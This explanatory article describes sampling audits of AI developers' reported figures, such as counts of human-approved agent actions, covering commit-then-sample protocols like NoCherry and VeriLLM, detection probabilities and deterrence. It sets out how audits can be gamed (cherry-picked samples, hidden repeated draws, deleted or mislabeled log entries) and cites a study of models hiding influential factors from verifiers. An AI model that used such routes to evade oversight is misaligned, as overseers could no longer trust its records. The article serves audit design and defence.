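# Sampling audits of AI developers' reported outputs, logs and totals

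## What does a sampling audit of an AI developer's figures check?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) report figures about their systems, such as how many actions an AI agent took, how many of those a person approved, how many tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) a customer has to pay for, and how much computing a training run used. An outside auditor can rarely examine every record behind such a figure. In a sampling audit, the auditor picks some of the records at random, checks each one thoroughly, and infers how far to trust the figure as a whole. Factories, accountants and election officials have worked this way for decades. Auditing AI developers this way is much newer, and a good part of the theory comes from those older fields.

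A developer might report that in one quarter its AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by using software tools) took 100,000 external actions, such as sending an email outside the company or paying an invoice, and that a person approved 80,000 of them beforehand. Each action is a *unit*, the item that an auditor samples and checks. The 80,000 is the *reported total*, which the developer obtained by counting units. This total is based on a *log*, a list of 100,000 records, one per action, each marked "approved" or "not approved".

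Before looking at any record, the auditor fixes two numbers. The *tolerance* is the largest error in the total that the auditor will accept, here 1,000 approvals. The reported 80,000 is close enough if the true count is 79,300, but not if it is 78,500. The *risk limit* is the largest chance that the auditor will confirm a total whose error exceeds the tolerance, here 5%. So if people approved fewer than 79,000 of the actions, there must be at least a 95% chance that the auditor does not confirm the figure. The risk limit is not the share of log entries that may be false, nor is it the probability that a confirmed figure is wrong. That probability also depends on how often developers report wrong figures.

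### Three links between the total and the actions

For the developer's figures to be right, three things must hold:

1. The total equals the sum of the log: exactly 80,000 entries carry the mark "approved".
2. Each log entry is true of its action: where the entry reads "approved", a person did approve that action before the agent took it.
3. Every action is in the log: the agents took no external action that left no entry.

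Each of these can fail while the others hold. Suppose only 78,000 entries carry the mark, and someone at the company added them up wrongly. If every entry is true, an auditor who checks a sample of entries against the actions will find nothing wrong, even though the total is off by twice the tolerance. A computer can catch this error in a moment by counting the marks in all 100,000 entries, so sampling is unnecessary. Election audits that compare machine records with paper ballots include the same step. According to *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017), auditors first confirm that the voting system's detailed tallies add up to the reported outcome, and then check randomly selected tallies against the paper.

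Now suppose the sum is right but 2,000 of the 80,000 approval marks are false. Sampling can find this kind of failure. The false marks make up 2.5% of the marked entries, so a random sample of 200 marked entries would contain five of them on average.

Finally, suppose the log's entries are accurate, but the agents took another 5,000 actions, none of them approved, by a route that isn't logged. The count of 80,000 approvals is still correct, but the agents took 105,000 actions rather than 100,000, and 25,000 of them without approval rather than 20,000. The approved share is about 76%, not the 80% a reader would calculate from the developer's report. Even a check of all 100,000 log entries would miss this, because the extra actions have no entries.

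The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets the rules for audits of listed companies in the United States, addresses omitted records in *AS 2315*, its standard on sampling. An auditor who samples recorded items cannot detect that a company left items out, and must sample from another source that includes them. For example, to find sales that a company failed to book, the auditor can sample shipping documents and look for each shipment in the accounts. The list from which an auditor draws is the *sampling frame*, and a unit missing from it cannot be selected, however large the sample.

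An auditor tests for *occurrence*, which means that every event in the records happened, by tracing log entries to actions. The auditor tests for *completeness*, which means that the records include every event, by tracing actions to log entries. Together, occurrence and completeness almost amount to *correspondence*, a one-to-one match between log entries and the actions they are said to record, but they don't rule out duplicate entries. If the log has two entries for one approved email, the email happened and the log includes it, but the count is one too high.

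Testing whether a log is complete requires a separate list of actions kept by somebody else. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, uses the term *second writer* for a party or component outside the audited party's control that keeps its own record of the same events. The paper's example is a company's mail gateway, the server that every outgoing email must pass through. In a case Zhao invented for teaching, without running any agent, the agent's log lists three external emails with attachments, while the gateway's log shows four from the same account. The agent's log still has a valid digital signature, because a signature protects existing entries but can't show that an email was never entered.

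### Checking a single action

Before the auditor draws the sample, the developer should no longer be able to change the log. Otherwise it could wait to learn which 200 entries the auditor wants and alter those. The usual safeguard is a *commitment*, a cryptographic fingerprint of the records, published before anyone knows which of them will be sampled. If the developer later changes a single character of an entry, the fingerprint no longer matches. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, have built software that does this for private AI data and uses public random numbers to pick the sample. They have tested it on local servers but not yet deployed it in production, and they plan to use it first on test questions and model responses, not agent logs. They note that a sample of committed items shows the quality of those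 items, but not whether the data holder left anything out. A commitment also doesn't show that the log was accurate when the developer committed to it.

Suppose the draw picks entry 41,207, an email that the log marks as approved. In a *comparison audit*, the auditor compares this entry with independent evidence about the email. An entry's *overstatement* is the amount by which it moves the total in the developer's favour compared with the truth. If the evidence shows that nobody approved the email, the overstatement is 1. A correct entry has an overstatement of 0, and an approved email that the log wrongly marks "not approved" has −1. If the log is complete and has no duplicates, the error in the total is the sum of the overstatements over all entries. With 1,500 false approvals and 700 missed ones, the reported total is 800 too high, which is within the tolerance.

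A *polling audit* does not use the marks. The auditor draws actions at random, checks the evidence to see which ones a person approved, and tests whether the share is compatible with 80,000 in 100,000. Without the log's record of each action, the auditor usually needs a much larger sample, but can still do the audit when nobody can match log entries to the evidence.

The auditor has to know what counts as an approval. In Zhao's teaching case, the company's policy requires a grant, meaning a permission for a named recipient and attachment that a signed-in person approved and the company's authorization server recorded. For one email, the agent's log holds only a click on "confirm" in the chat window and the server has no matching grant, so under the policy that email had no approval. The policy also lets a person approve a batch of documents for one recipient at once. A total of 80,000 approved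 actions might therefore reflect 80,000 human decisions or 8,000, and the total doesn't show which. Zhao recommends settling four things before anyone reads a record: the policy and its version, the actions and period, the records and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. A sampling audit seems to need all four too, although Zhao doesn't address sampling.

A *disputed unit* is a sampled unit whose match or classification the auditor and the developer cannot settle from the available records. In another of Zhao's examples, the disputed unit is an email. The agent's log lists no grant for it, and the server's log for that hour disappeared in a storage migration, so nobody can tell whether a grant existed.

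If all goes well, the auditor confirms the total. This provides an *aggregate guarantee*, a statement about the total or the error rate that doesn't establish whether any particular unit is correct. The auditor could confirm the total even if nobody approved 1,000 of the actions marked as approved, or more if errors in the other direction cancel some of them out. A *per-unit guarantee* is about one particular unit, for example that a person approved the email behind entry 41,207. The auditor can give that guarantee for an entry in the sample after checking it against good evidence, but not for the tens of thousands of entries outside the sample. A confirmed total is therefore little comfort to a reader who worries about one disastrous payment rather than the average.

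### A true figure and a safe model

A sampling audit checks only whether a statement about past events is accurate, not how capable or dangerous the agents are. Researchers study capability and danger through evaluations, in which they give a model test tasks, observe what it does, and try to predict how it will behave elsewhere. An auditor could confirm the figure of 80,000 exactly even if the approvers clicked "yes" without reading and half the emails did harm. Zhao writes that even complete records can't show what an approver understood, and that no audit of records can settle the claim "our agent is safe", because it specifies no policy, period, records or decision rule.

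The statistical purpose also differs. *Audit Sampling* (1992), by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), explains that an opinion pollster or medical researcher samples to estimate an unknown, while an auditor generally tries to corroborate an amount the client has already compiled.

The two activities overlap because an evaluation score is itself a reported figure. If a developer reports that its model solved 412 of 500 test tasks, an auditor can check whether the records of the 500 runs support that figure. This doesn't establish whether the tasks measure anything useful. Zhao describes a benchmark for spotting agents with more permissions than they need. On one of its six data sources, a rule that uses only the order of the declarations gets a perfect score of 1.000. Anyone can reproduce that score, but it reflects how the benchmark's makers assembled the data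 rather than skill at finding excess permissions.

### Factories, accounts and ballots

The tolerance and the risk limit both go back to factory inspection. In the 1920s, engineers in the Bell System, the American telephone group, needed a way to decide whether to accept a batch of parts without testing every one. Dodge and Romig set out the method in *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (1941) and published it as a book, *Sampling inspection tables*, in 1944. The inspector chooses the highest tolerable percentage of defective parts in a batch and a "consumer's risk", the chance of accepting a batch with exactly that percentage. For a batch of 1,000 parts, a tolerance of 3% and a risk of 10%, one plan is to test 170 parts and accept the batch if no more than two are defective. Otherwise the inspector tests the rest.

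Testing 75 parts and allowing no defects gives the same protection, but it leads to more testing overall if 0.45% of the factory's parts are normally defective. The smaller sample then triggers a full inspection in 29% of batches, against 4% for the larger one, which raises the average number of tests per batch from 205 to 340.

Dodge and Romig wrote that sampling does not ensure that each piece conforms, and that the defect count is used to decide what to do with the batch, not to estimate its quality. NIST, the US standards institute, still gives that decision as the main purpose of acceptance sampling. An audit of the approval log can work the same way, with a tolerance, a risk, and a rule that ends in either acceptance or a fuller check. Other parts of the method fit badly. A factory inspector has the part itself and can replace it if it fails. An auditor of an AI developer has a record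 of a past action, and if an agent sent an email without prior approval, nobody can fix that afterward. Dodge and Romig also wanted all the pieces in a batch to be made under the same conditions. A quarter's agent activity may not meet that condition if the developer changed the model or the approval rules partway through.

Financial auditors began sampling because companies became too large for them to check every transaction. According to the AICPA, many audits still covered every transaction at the start of the twentieth century. Auditors used samples long before they had a theory of sampling. In 1955 the institute published a comparison of how much several accountants would sample in the same case, and it found "no clear-cut pattern". One of its committees concluded only in 1962 that statistical sampling was permissible. In 1963, according to the National Academies, Stringer reported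 the idea of sampling individual dollars instead of accounts, so that large amounts are selected more often. This method may suit figures such as tokens billed, where one log entry can be a thousand times as large as another.

Financial auditing is in some ways the closest model for auditing AI logs, because in both cases someone with an interest in the figure compiles it first. The PCAOB has near equivalents of the tolerance ("tolerable misstatement") and the risk limit ("risk of incorrect acceptance"). However, AI logs mostly lack matching records held by another party. A sale leaves records with the customer, the carrier and the bank, and an auditor can write to each of them. Zhao points out that there is normally no such outside record to compare with an agent's log, because only the agent records every action.

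The strict form of the guarantee comes from election audits. California has required a hand count of ballots in 1% of precincts since 1965, but *Conservative statistical post-election audits* (Stark, 2008) showed that no flat percentage short of 100 gives high confidence in every contest, because far less error can overturn a close race. Earlier statistical work had calculated how many precincts to sample to find at least one error, but it gave no rule for what to do after finding one, and small errors are routine. Stark's procedure assumes that the reported winner is wrong until the sample gives strong evidence otherwise. Officials keep counting until they have that evidence or have counted every ballot by hand. *SOBA* (2011) credits Stark with the first method of this kind, called a "risk-limiting" audit.

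An auditor of AI logs can use this same burden of proof, along with the idea of an overstatement, which Stark defined for the winner's margin. In an election, that margin determines how much error matters. A count of approvals has no winner or loser, and therefore no margin, so somebody has to choose how much error matters, in this case 1,000.

The larger gap is that an AI audit may have no equivalent of the paper ballot. Stark could assume that the truth is whatever the hand tally shows, because the paper exists apart from the machine's record of it. A machine that misreads a ballot doesn't change the voter's mark, and officials can guard the ballots, count them and retrieve the same one again. The paper is reliable only if it is stored securely, so election experts add a separate compliance audit of seals, custody and ballot numbers. Some agent actions leave comparable evidence, such as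 an email that passes through a gateway or a payment that appears on a bank's books. Others, such as filling in a form on a stranger's website, may leave no trace that the auditor can obtain except the line in the agent's own log. Approvals are even harder to check, since an approval is often just a click that the developer's own interface recorded. If that is the only evidence for entry 41,207, the auditor is comparing the developer's record with itself and will find a match whether or not anyone approved the email.

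## How can the sample be drawn so that the developer cannot steer it?

An auditor can generalize from 200 log entries to 100,000 only if the 200 were picked at random. A developer that picks them can hand over 200 entries it knows to be sound, whatever the other 99,800 are like. The auditor could test whether the sample looks typical of the log, but a careful cheat can pass such tests. Lafargue, Laurindo Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, built deceptive samples for discrimination audits in which a company gives the auditor part of its data. In one dataset on incomes, one group got the good outcome at 0.67 times the rate of the other, short of the 0.8 that rules often require. The researchers raised that ratio to 0.95 in a 10% sample just by changing how often real people from the data were included, and the sample passed all seven statistical tests. On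 some other datasets, they could hardly raise the ratio without failing a test.

If a single auditor draws the sample in private, the developer has less influence over it, but everyone else has to trust the auditor. The auditor might have picked easy entries to please a paying client, or told the client in advance which entries to tidy up, and an honest auditor could not prove otherwise. NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons*, a project to supply public random numbers, aims among other things to keep auditors from biasing selections (or being accused of it) and to keep audited parties from knowing the selections beforehand.

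A fixed public rule, such as "every 500th entry", is easy for outsiders to check, but the developer can plan around it. *TensorCommitments* (2026) describes the same weakness in audits of a language model's layers. If the selection rule is deterministic, the model's operator knows which layers the audit will never examine and can cheat there. The remedy is to draw the layers with fresh randomness after the operator has published its commitment.

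This order, a commitment followed by a random draw that neither side controls, is called commit-then-sample. Karamuk and colleagues trace the idea back well before AI audits. RFC 3797, a 2004 internet standards document, describes how to choose committee members this way. The organizers publish the list of candidates, then wait for random inputs from sources they announced in advance. Election officials likewise fix the list of ballots before they draw from it.

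### From log to sample in NoCherry

Karamuk and colleagues call their version of commit-then-sample NoCherry. An auditor could apply its steps to the log of 100,000 agent actions as well as to test questions.

The developer starts by computing a *hash* of each entry, a short fingerprint that a standard formula derives from the entry's contents. Hashes alone could leak the log. If an entry can only read "approved" or "not approved", an outsider could hash both versions and see which one matches. To prevent this, the developer joins a secret random string, called a *salt*, to the entry's hash and hashes the result again. It then lists the 100,000 salted hashes, adds the sampling rate (0.2%, for a sample of 200) and signs the list, which serves as its commitment.

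Next, the developer sends the commitment to several servers run by independent operators. The servers record when it arrived but never receive the entries.

Then everyone waits for a value from a *randomness beacon*, a public service that publishes random values on a fixed schedule. Nobody can predict a value beforehand, and anyone can verify it afterward. NoCherry uses a beacon called drand, which publishes one value per three-second round. The commitment names the current round, and the value from two rounds later determines the sample. A server must refuse any commitment that arrives later than one second before that value is due.

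The round needs to be named in advance because the commitment could otherwise reach one server just before a new beacon value is published and another just after, and the two servers would then select different samples. Karamuk and colleagues left out this rule in 420 trials with three local servers, most of them with artificial delays. The servers used different beacon values in 211 trials, and in 208 of those they also selected different samples. With the rule, all 807 accepted submissions used the right round.

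Once the beacon value is published, each server combines it with a hash of the commitment, uses the result to shuffle the list, and takes 200 entries. The calculation is deterministic, so anyone who repeats it gets the same 200. Each server then signs a *receipt* containing the commitment, its time of arrival, the beacon value and the selected hashes. A second mode, suited to developers that register entries one at a time, decides separately whether to select each entry, so the sample size varies.

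Finally, the developer opens the 200 entries by revealing their contents and salts. The auditor recomputes the hashes and compares them with the commitment. Any selected entry the developer doesn't open counts as a failure. Otherwise, the developer could withhold the entries that would embarrass it. Karamuk and colleagues point out that audit standards also count a selected item as a failure if the auditor cannot examine it. The developer may volunteer extra entries, but it labels them separately so that they aren't mistaken for part of the random sample.

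Anyone with the receipts and the opened entries can repeat all these checks without contacting the servers, even after they have shut down. If the entries are confidential, the developer could open them to the auditor alone. Outsiders could still confirm which 200 hashes the beacon picked, but they would depend on the auditor for what the entries contained.

These steps take little computing time or storage. On a laptop, Karamuk and colleagues took 200 milliseconds to salt and commit 100,000 items, 85 milliseconds to sign the commitment and 119 milliseconds to check a receipt. Checking 10,000 opened items against their hashes took about a third of a second. The commitment needs 67 bytes per item, or 6.7 megabytes for the whole log. Hashing takes longer if the items are large, at about 25 seconds for 10 gigabytes. These figures exclude the audit's main work, which is finding out whether a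 person approved each of the 200 actions.

The commitment fixes the log, but not necessarily the evidence for it. Seconds after the draw, the developer knows which 200 approvals the auditor will check. If it also keeps the approval records, it could forge any missing ones before the auditor asks for them. NoCherry accepts a folder as an item, so the developer could commit each log entry together with its approval record. To cheat, it would then have to forge records for all the false approvals in advance, rather than only for the few in the sample. Evidence kept by a separate person or system, such as a mail gateway's log, avoids the problem as long as the developer can't edit it.

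### Repeated and abandoned draws

A developer that can't predict the draw can still try to repeat it. It could prepare five commitments to the same log, each with the entries in a different order or with new salts, and register all of them. The commitment helps seed the shuffle, so each version leads to a different sample. The developer could then show the auditor a commitment whose sample misses the false entries and not disclose the others.

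Karamuk and colleagues calculate how much hidden draws help the developer. Suppose 10 of 1,000 items are bad and the sample contains 100 items. With one draw, the probability that the sample misses every bad item is 0.35. With five hidden draws, the developer needs only one that misses them all, and the probability rises to 0.88. Repetition also weakens the threat of punishment. If the data contain a single bad item and the sample covers 10%, a penalty of nine times the gain is enough to make cheating unprofitable on average. With five hidden draws, the penalty would have to be 99,999 times the gain.

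NoCherry allows only one commitment per name. Before the audit, the auditor and the developer agree on a name, which consists of the developer's signing key, a label such as "agent log" and a sequence number. The auditor also decides which servers must supply receipts. An honest server registers one commitment under each name and refuses a second. The auditor requires a receipt from every chosen server for the same commitment, so one honest server is enough to prevent a second complete set. If the developer registers different versions with different honest servers, no version gets all its receipts.

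The developer can still try to get a second draw. It sees the selection as soon as the beacon value is published. If it dislikes the result, it can discard its receipts, falsely claim that a server never answered, and ask to start again under a new name. The excuse is plausible because servers do sometimes reject a commitment that arrives late. In the tests, 14 of 140 submissions failed to get receipts from all three servers even with the better of two methods for choosing the round. These failures occurred only when the researchers had spread the arrivals over 2.5 seconds or more.

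The auditor asks every required server what it registered under the agreed name, rather than relying on the developer's account. If any server holds a commitment signed by the developer, the audit must use that commitment, and it fails without a full set of receipts and opened entries. A new name is acceptable only if all the servers answer and none of them lists the old one. This is harsh on an honest developer, which fails the audit if one server has a genuine fault. Karamuk and colleagues suggest using a later beacon round to give submissions more time.

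The rule does not protect an auditor who accepts any name or key the developer offers, because new keys are easy to create. In the first planned use, a video benchmark shared by several institutions, each institution gets one invited account. An auditor of a single AI developer could do much the same by fixing the developer's key in the contract.

### What outsiders still have to trust

NoCherry replaces trust in one auditor with two weaker assumptions (plus the usual ones about hashes and digital signatures). One is that at least one required server is honest about arrival times and names. If all the required servers colluded with the developer, they could register a commitment after the draw and backdate it, and the receipts would look normal. An auditor who runs one of these servers doesn't need to trust the others, and a reader who distrusts that auditor can still rely on a different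 server. Karamuk and colleagues would like to add a public log of all registrations, which would expose servers that leave some out, but the protocol doesn't have one yet.

The other assumption is that the developer can't predict the beacon. Members of the League of Entropy, a coalition of 15 independent organizations according to drand's *Join us as a partner!*, run drand. Each beacon value needs contributions from a minimum number of their computers, the threshold, which must be more than half. According to drand's *Security Model*, an attacker who controls that many can calculate every future value but can't change any of them. Prediction alone would be enough to steer the draw. A developer that knew the coming value could reorder its log in private until the draw missed the false entries, and the rule about names wouldn't catch this because the developer would register only that version.

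*drand v2.0 security post-mortem* (McClurg, 2025) describes a real example of this risk, a flaw in the drand software that dated from June 2024 and was found in February 2025. The flaw let one operator issue commands in the other operators' names, gradually remove them from the group, and obtain the group's whole secret key. The developers released a fix a day after a League member reported the flaw. McClurg writes that an attack would have been obvious to many people and that none took place on any major installation.

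A beacon with a single operator, such as NIST's, would again require outsiders to trust one party, although perhaps one with no stake in the result. The NoCherry software currently accepts only drand.

### VeriLLM's audit draw

*VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies commit-then-sample to a different problem. In its system, independent computers run a language model for users, and others, the verifiers, recompute the work to check it. A verifier could skip the computation and report that all is well. To prevent this, each verifier must post a commitment to the intermediate numbers from its own computation on a blockchain, a public ledger that nobody can quietly rewrite. A scheduler draws the positions at which verifiers must reveal their numbers only after the commitments are posted. A verifier whose numbers are too far off loses money it has deposited. Wang and colleagues built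 a prototype and tested it with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model.

The scheduler makes the draw with a *verifiable random function*. It inputs the task, the posted commitments and a secret key, and gets a random-looking value and a proof that anyone can check. Only one value is valid for a given input and key, so the scheduler can't choose a different one. The blockchain serves the same purpose as NoCherry's registration servers, and the scheduler's key the same purpose as the beacon.

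The second substitution is the weaker one. Wang and colleagues assume that nobody can predict the value before the scheduler computes it, but the scheduler can compute it whenever it likes. If it colluded with a verifier, the two could try out commitments in private until one gave a draw that suited them. With a public beacon, neither could do that without also controlling enough of the beacon's operators.

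In their security analysis, Wang and colleagues instead describe the draw as a hash of all the posted commitments, with no secret key. The last verifier to post could then calculate the draw for each commitment it was considering, without the scheduler's help. In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) measured how long this kind of search takes in a related system, where the audited party commits to the steps of a model's computation and the commitment alone determines which steps it must prove. With GPT-2, an early and small language model, each new attempt took about 12.5 milliseconds on a laptop. In Lim and Yong's remedy, which resembles NoCherry's, an outside service records exactly one commitment per request, and the random value comes from another source afterward.

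### Entries that never reach the commitment

A developer might commit to made-up hashes, hoping to write the entries later. NoCherry exposes this whenever the beacon picks one of those hashes, because the developer can't produce a matching entry. However, the beacon can't pick an entry that was never on the list, and Karamuk and colleagues leave it to other evidence to show that the list is complete. Suppose the developer deletes the entries for 2,000 unapproved actions the night before it commits, and reports 98,000 actions instead of 100,000. The beacon will still draw a random sample from the remaining entries, and every receipt will be valid.

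## What does a clean sample show about one entry and about the whole log?

Suppose the log is complete, the draw was fair, and every sampled entry turns out to be true. What the auditor can conclude then depends mostly on how many false entries it would take to matter. A clean sample of 300 is good evidence against 1% of the entries being false, but almost no evidence against there being ten false entries in a log of 100,000.

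### The chance of drawing a false entry

Let N be the number of entries in the log, k the number of false ones, and m the number the auditor draws. The first entry drawn is true with probability (N − k)/N. If it is true, N − k − 1 of the remaining N − 1 entries are true, so the second is true with probability (N − k − 1)/(N − 1), and so on. The product of the m fractions is the probability that the sample contains no false entries.

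Counting samples leads to the same answer. There are C(N, m) different samples of m entries, all equally likely, and C(N − k, m) of them contain only true entries. The chance that the sample contains at least one false entry is therefore

1 − C(N − k, m) / C(N, m).

If the sample is a small part of the log, removing the drawn entries hardly changes the mix of those that remain, so 1 − (1 − k/N)^m is close enough. This formula assumes the auditor puts each entry back before the next draw. *A Unified Evaluation of Two-Candidate Ballot-Polling Election Auditing Methods* (Huang, Rivest and colleagues, 2020) notes that putting ballots back makes little difference unless the auditor samples a substantial fraction of them, such as 20% or more.

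If 1% of the entries are false, each draw has a 0.99 probability of missing them, and the probability that 299 draws all miss is 0.99^299, or 4.95%. By the exact formula, 298 draws are enough to get below 5%. In the running example, 1% of the log is 1,000 entries, equal to the tolerance. But errors in opposite directions can cancel in the total, so testing the total requires a different calculation.

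The same 299 checks are much less useful when there are fewer false entries:

| False entries among 100,000 | Chance that 299 checks include at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95% | 298 |
| 100 | 26% | about 2,950 |
| 10 | 3% | about 25,900 |
| 1 | 0.3% | 95,000 |

With ten false entries, the approximation gives almost 30,000 checks, but 25,900 are enough. The two figures differ because the auditor is drawing about a quarter of the log, and each true entry removed raises the share of false entries among those left.

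If a given percentage of entries are false, the size of the log barely affects the chance of catching one, so 299 clean checks would provide as much evidence about ten million entries as about 100,000. But if the number of false entries is fixed, the chance depends mainly on the fraction of the log sampled. Karamuk and colleagues calculate that a 10% sample includes at least one of ten bad items with probability 0.67 if there are 100 items, and 0.65 if there are 10,000. They conclude that random audits work against widespread manipulation but are weak against a handful of bad items.

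An auditor can also solve the approximation for the sample size m. To keep the chance of missing every false entry to at most α when a share ρ of the entries is false, m must be at least log(α)/log(1 − ρ). *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) applies this rule to AI research agents. Its audits had to show, with a 1% risk of error, that a certain outcome occurs in fewer than 5% of an agent's runs. That takes 90 runs without the outcome, and the audits used 96. Even if the outcome occurred in only 1% of runs, 96 runs would include it at least once with probability 0.62.

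Even a log with few false entries may not produce a clean sample. If one of the 299 sampled entries is false, the 95% upper bound on the log's error rate rises from 1% to about 1.6%.

These figures also assume that the auditor draws entries one at a time from the whole log. An auditor may find it easier to draw 30 agent sessions and check ten actions in each, but entries from the same session are likely to be true or false together, for instance because the approval screen was broken that day. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* (Stevenson, 2021) gives the correction that vets use for animals in herds. The number of checks must be multiplied by 1 + (b − 1)ρ, where b is the number of units checked per group and ρ here measures how alike the members of a group are, from 0 to 1. With ten actions per session and a ρ of 0.2, the factor is 2.8. The 300 checks are then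 equivalent to about 107 independent ones, and a clean result bounds the error rate at about 2.8%, not 1%.

### Checked entries, unchecked entries and the threat of a check

If the sample is clean, the auditor can vouch for each of the 299 checked entries, as far as the evidence for that entry goes. For the other 99,701, the auditor has only an upper bound on the log's error rate.

The bound on the whole log doesn't apply to each part of it. Suppose 900 entries are false, which is within the 1% bound, and all of them come from one team whose agents took 1,000 actions. Then 90% of that team's entries are false, and a reader who cares about one of that team's entries learns very little from the bound on the whole log.

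Before the draw, every entry has the same known chance of inspection, here 0.3%. This may discourage the developer from writing false entries, but it doesn't show whether any given entry is true.

How much a sampling audit discourages cheating depends on the penalty. In the model that Karamuk and colleagues use, a developer gains G if a false entry escapes and loses R if the auditor catches it. The developer does at least as well by being honest if the chance of being caught is at least G/(G + R). If it writes a single false entry and has a 0.3% chance of being caught, the penalty must be about 333 times the gain. If it writes 1,000 false entries, it has a 95% chance of being caught, so a penalty of about one nineteenth of its total gain is enough. Bańka and Chudziak's *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) adds the cost of producing each kind of record. If a false approval needs forged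 evidence that costs more than an honest record, a smaller chance of detection is enough.

Repeated audits are more likely than a single audit to catch a practice that continues. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls each year and recognizes a deficient one 80% of the time. The auditor catches a given deficiency with probability 0.32 in one audit and 0.69 over three. But if a developer slips ten false approvals into an agent log every quarter, an auditor who checks 299 entries a quarter has only about a 30% chance of checking at least one of them over three years.

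Raising the penalty can't always replace checking. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) describes the paradox of penalties. In some inspection games, a heavier penalty makes cheating less attractive, so the auditor, whose checks are costly, checks less often. In equilibrium, there is as much cheating as before. A contract that fixes the sample size in advance should avoid this, because the auditor can't cut back.

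A false entry may also be an honest mistake. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which proposes that customers spot-check a company's fine-tuning and model runs, argues that a single detection destroys trust permanently. That may be fair for tampering with a computation, but a developer with an honest error rate of 0.1% in its approval log would have at least one false entry in a sample of 299 about 26% of the time. A ruinous penalty for any false entry would often punish such developers, so the auditor has to determine whether the entry was accidental or deliberate. Under the PCAOB standard, too, finding fraud ordinarily calls for a broader response than finding an error.

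All of this is arithmetic about a developer that coolly weighs gains against losses. It isn't evidence of how real ones behave.

### Rare actions with grave consequences

Deterrence is weakest where one false entry could do the most damage. Suppose 40 of the 100,000 actions were payments of more than $1 million. A random sample of 299 entries would include none of these payments 89% of the time.

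Drawing a separate sample from the 40 payments would save almost no work if even one unapproved payment is unacceptable. When a class contains one false entry, the chance of finding it equals the share of the class that the auditor checks. A 95% chance requires checking 38 of the 40 payments, so the auditor may as well check them all.

The PCAOB standard has the same rule in more general terms. Auditors should individually examine each item for which they cannot justify accepting any sampling risk, such as an item whose misstatement alone could reach the tolerance. They then sample only from the remaining items.

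This is the simplest use of *strata*, groups into which the auditor divides the log before drawing. The auditor checks every payment in the first stratum, which holds the 40 large payments, and draws about 300 actions from the second, which holds the remaining 99,960, to get a 1% bound. These roughly 340 checks provide a per-unit guarantee for every large payment and a rate guarantee for everything else.

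Classes in between are more awkward. Suppose 500 emails contained customer data, and the auditor wants a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry if five or more are false. By the exact formula, the auditor must check 225 emails, which is nearly half the class and not many fewer than for the whole log. According to the PCAOB standard, dividing items into similar groups may reduce the sample size, but that applies to a single conclusion about the whole. An auditor who wants a separate bound for each group needs a large enough sample from each.

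If the developer's own labels determine which actions count as grave, the developer can move an action out of that stratum by labeling it routine. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) studies a similar weakness in checks on language models' reports of which factors influenced their answers. If the verifier checks only the factors that the model reports as important, the model can escape a check by reporting a factor as unimportant. Setting aside 10% of the checks for factors drawn without regard to the report made truthful reporting more advantageous than hiding everything in almost all the cases tested.

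In the payments example, the 300 draws from the second stratum would already expose a developer that mislabeled thousands of actions, but a single disguised payment still has only a 0.3% chance of being inspected. Taking the list of large payments from the bank would be safer.

A developer can also spread its false entries over several strata. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks countries' declarations of nuclear material, plans for this. Bevill, Krieger and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards*, explain that inspectors make a sampling plan for each stratum, aimed at a country that takes a bomb's worth of material from that stratum alone. A country could instead take some from each. For an enrichment plant with made-up but representative figures, the hardest diversion to detect took about a fifth of the amount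 from depleted uranium and the rest from enriched uranium, and had an 11.2% chance of being detected. An auditor who sets a tolerance for each stratum of a log should likewise add up the false entries that could go undetected across all the strata.

### Why 95% confidence is not a 95% probability

The auditor might report "95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the entries are false". The 95% describes the method. If at least 1% of a log's entries were false, 299 checks would all come out clean less than 5% of the time. Many readers will misread the figure as a 95% probability that fewer than 1% of this log's entries are false.

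*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* makes the same point about confidence intervals. A 95% interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value in 95% of very many studies, if its assumptions are correct. One particular interval either contains the true value or doesn't. To give a probability that it does, a statistician needs a *prior*, an assumption about how likely the various values were before anyone saw the data. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of empirical studies, reports that people mistake the 95% for this probability in every population that researchers have investigated, including people with long experience.

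It's easier to see why the prior matters with many logs. Suppose auditors check 1,000 logs, each of which is either perfect or 1% false:

- If 500 are perfect, all 500 come out clean, along with about 25 of the bad ones. A clean log is then perfect with probability 95%.
- If only 100 are perfect, about 44 of the 900 bad logs also come out clean, and the probability is 69%.
- If 900 are perfect, it is above 99%.

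The sample and the confidence level are the same each time. Only the developers' honesty differs, and the auditor usually doesn't know how honest a given developer is.

Election auditors have separate names for the two quantities. Rivest's *Bayesian Tabulation Audits* (2018) uses "Bayesian risk limit" for a limit that depends on a prior, to distinguish it from the ordinary risk limit. Huang and colleagues call the probability that the reported outcome is wrong, given the sample, the "upset probability", and stress that it isn't the risk. In a simple two-candidate race, the two can be linked if the prior gives an exact tie a probability of one half and spreads the rest over outcomes in which the reported winner did win. An audit that stops once the upset probability falls below 5% then has a risk limit of about 5.3%.

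### The Predictive Value of Pass

Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, work out what a pass is worth for AI-generated texts, such as summaries in a digital library, when a reviewer has time to check only a few of the claims. Their *Predictive Value of Pass* (PVP) is the probability that a text is reliable, given that the reviewer found nothing wrong:

PVP = p / (p + (1 − p)q)

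Here p is the probability, before the check, that the text is reliable, and q is the probability that an unreliable text passes. If the text has n claims, f of them false, and the reviewer checks b at random, then q = C(n − f, b)/C(n, b). The same formula gives the probability that a random sample from a log misses every false entry.

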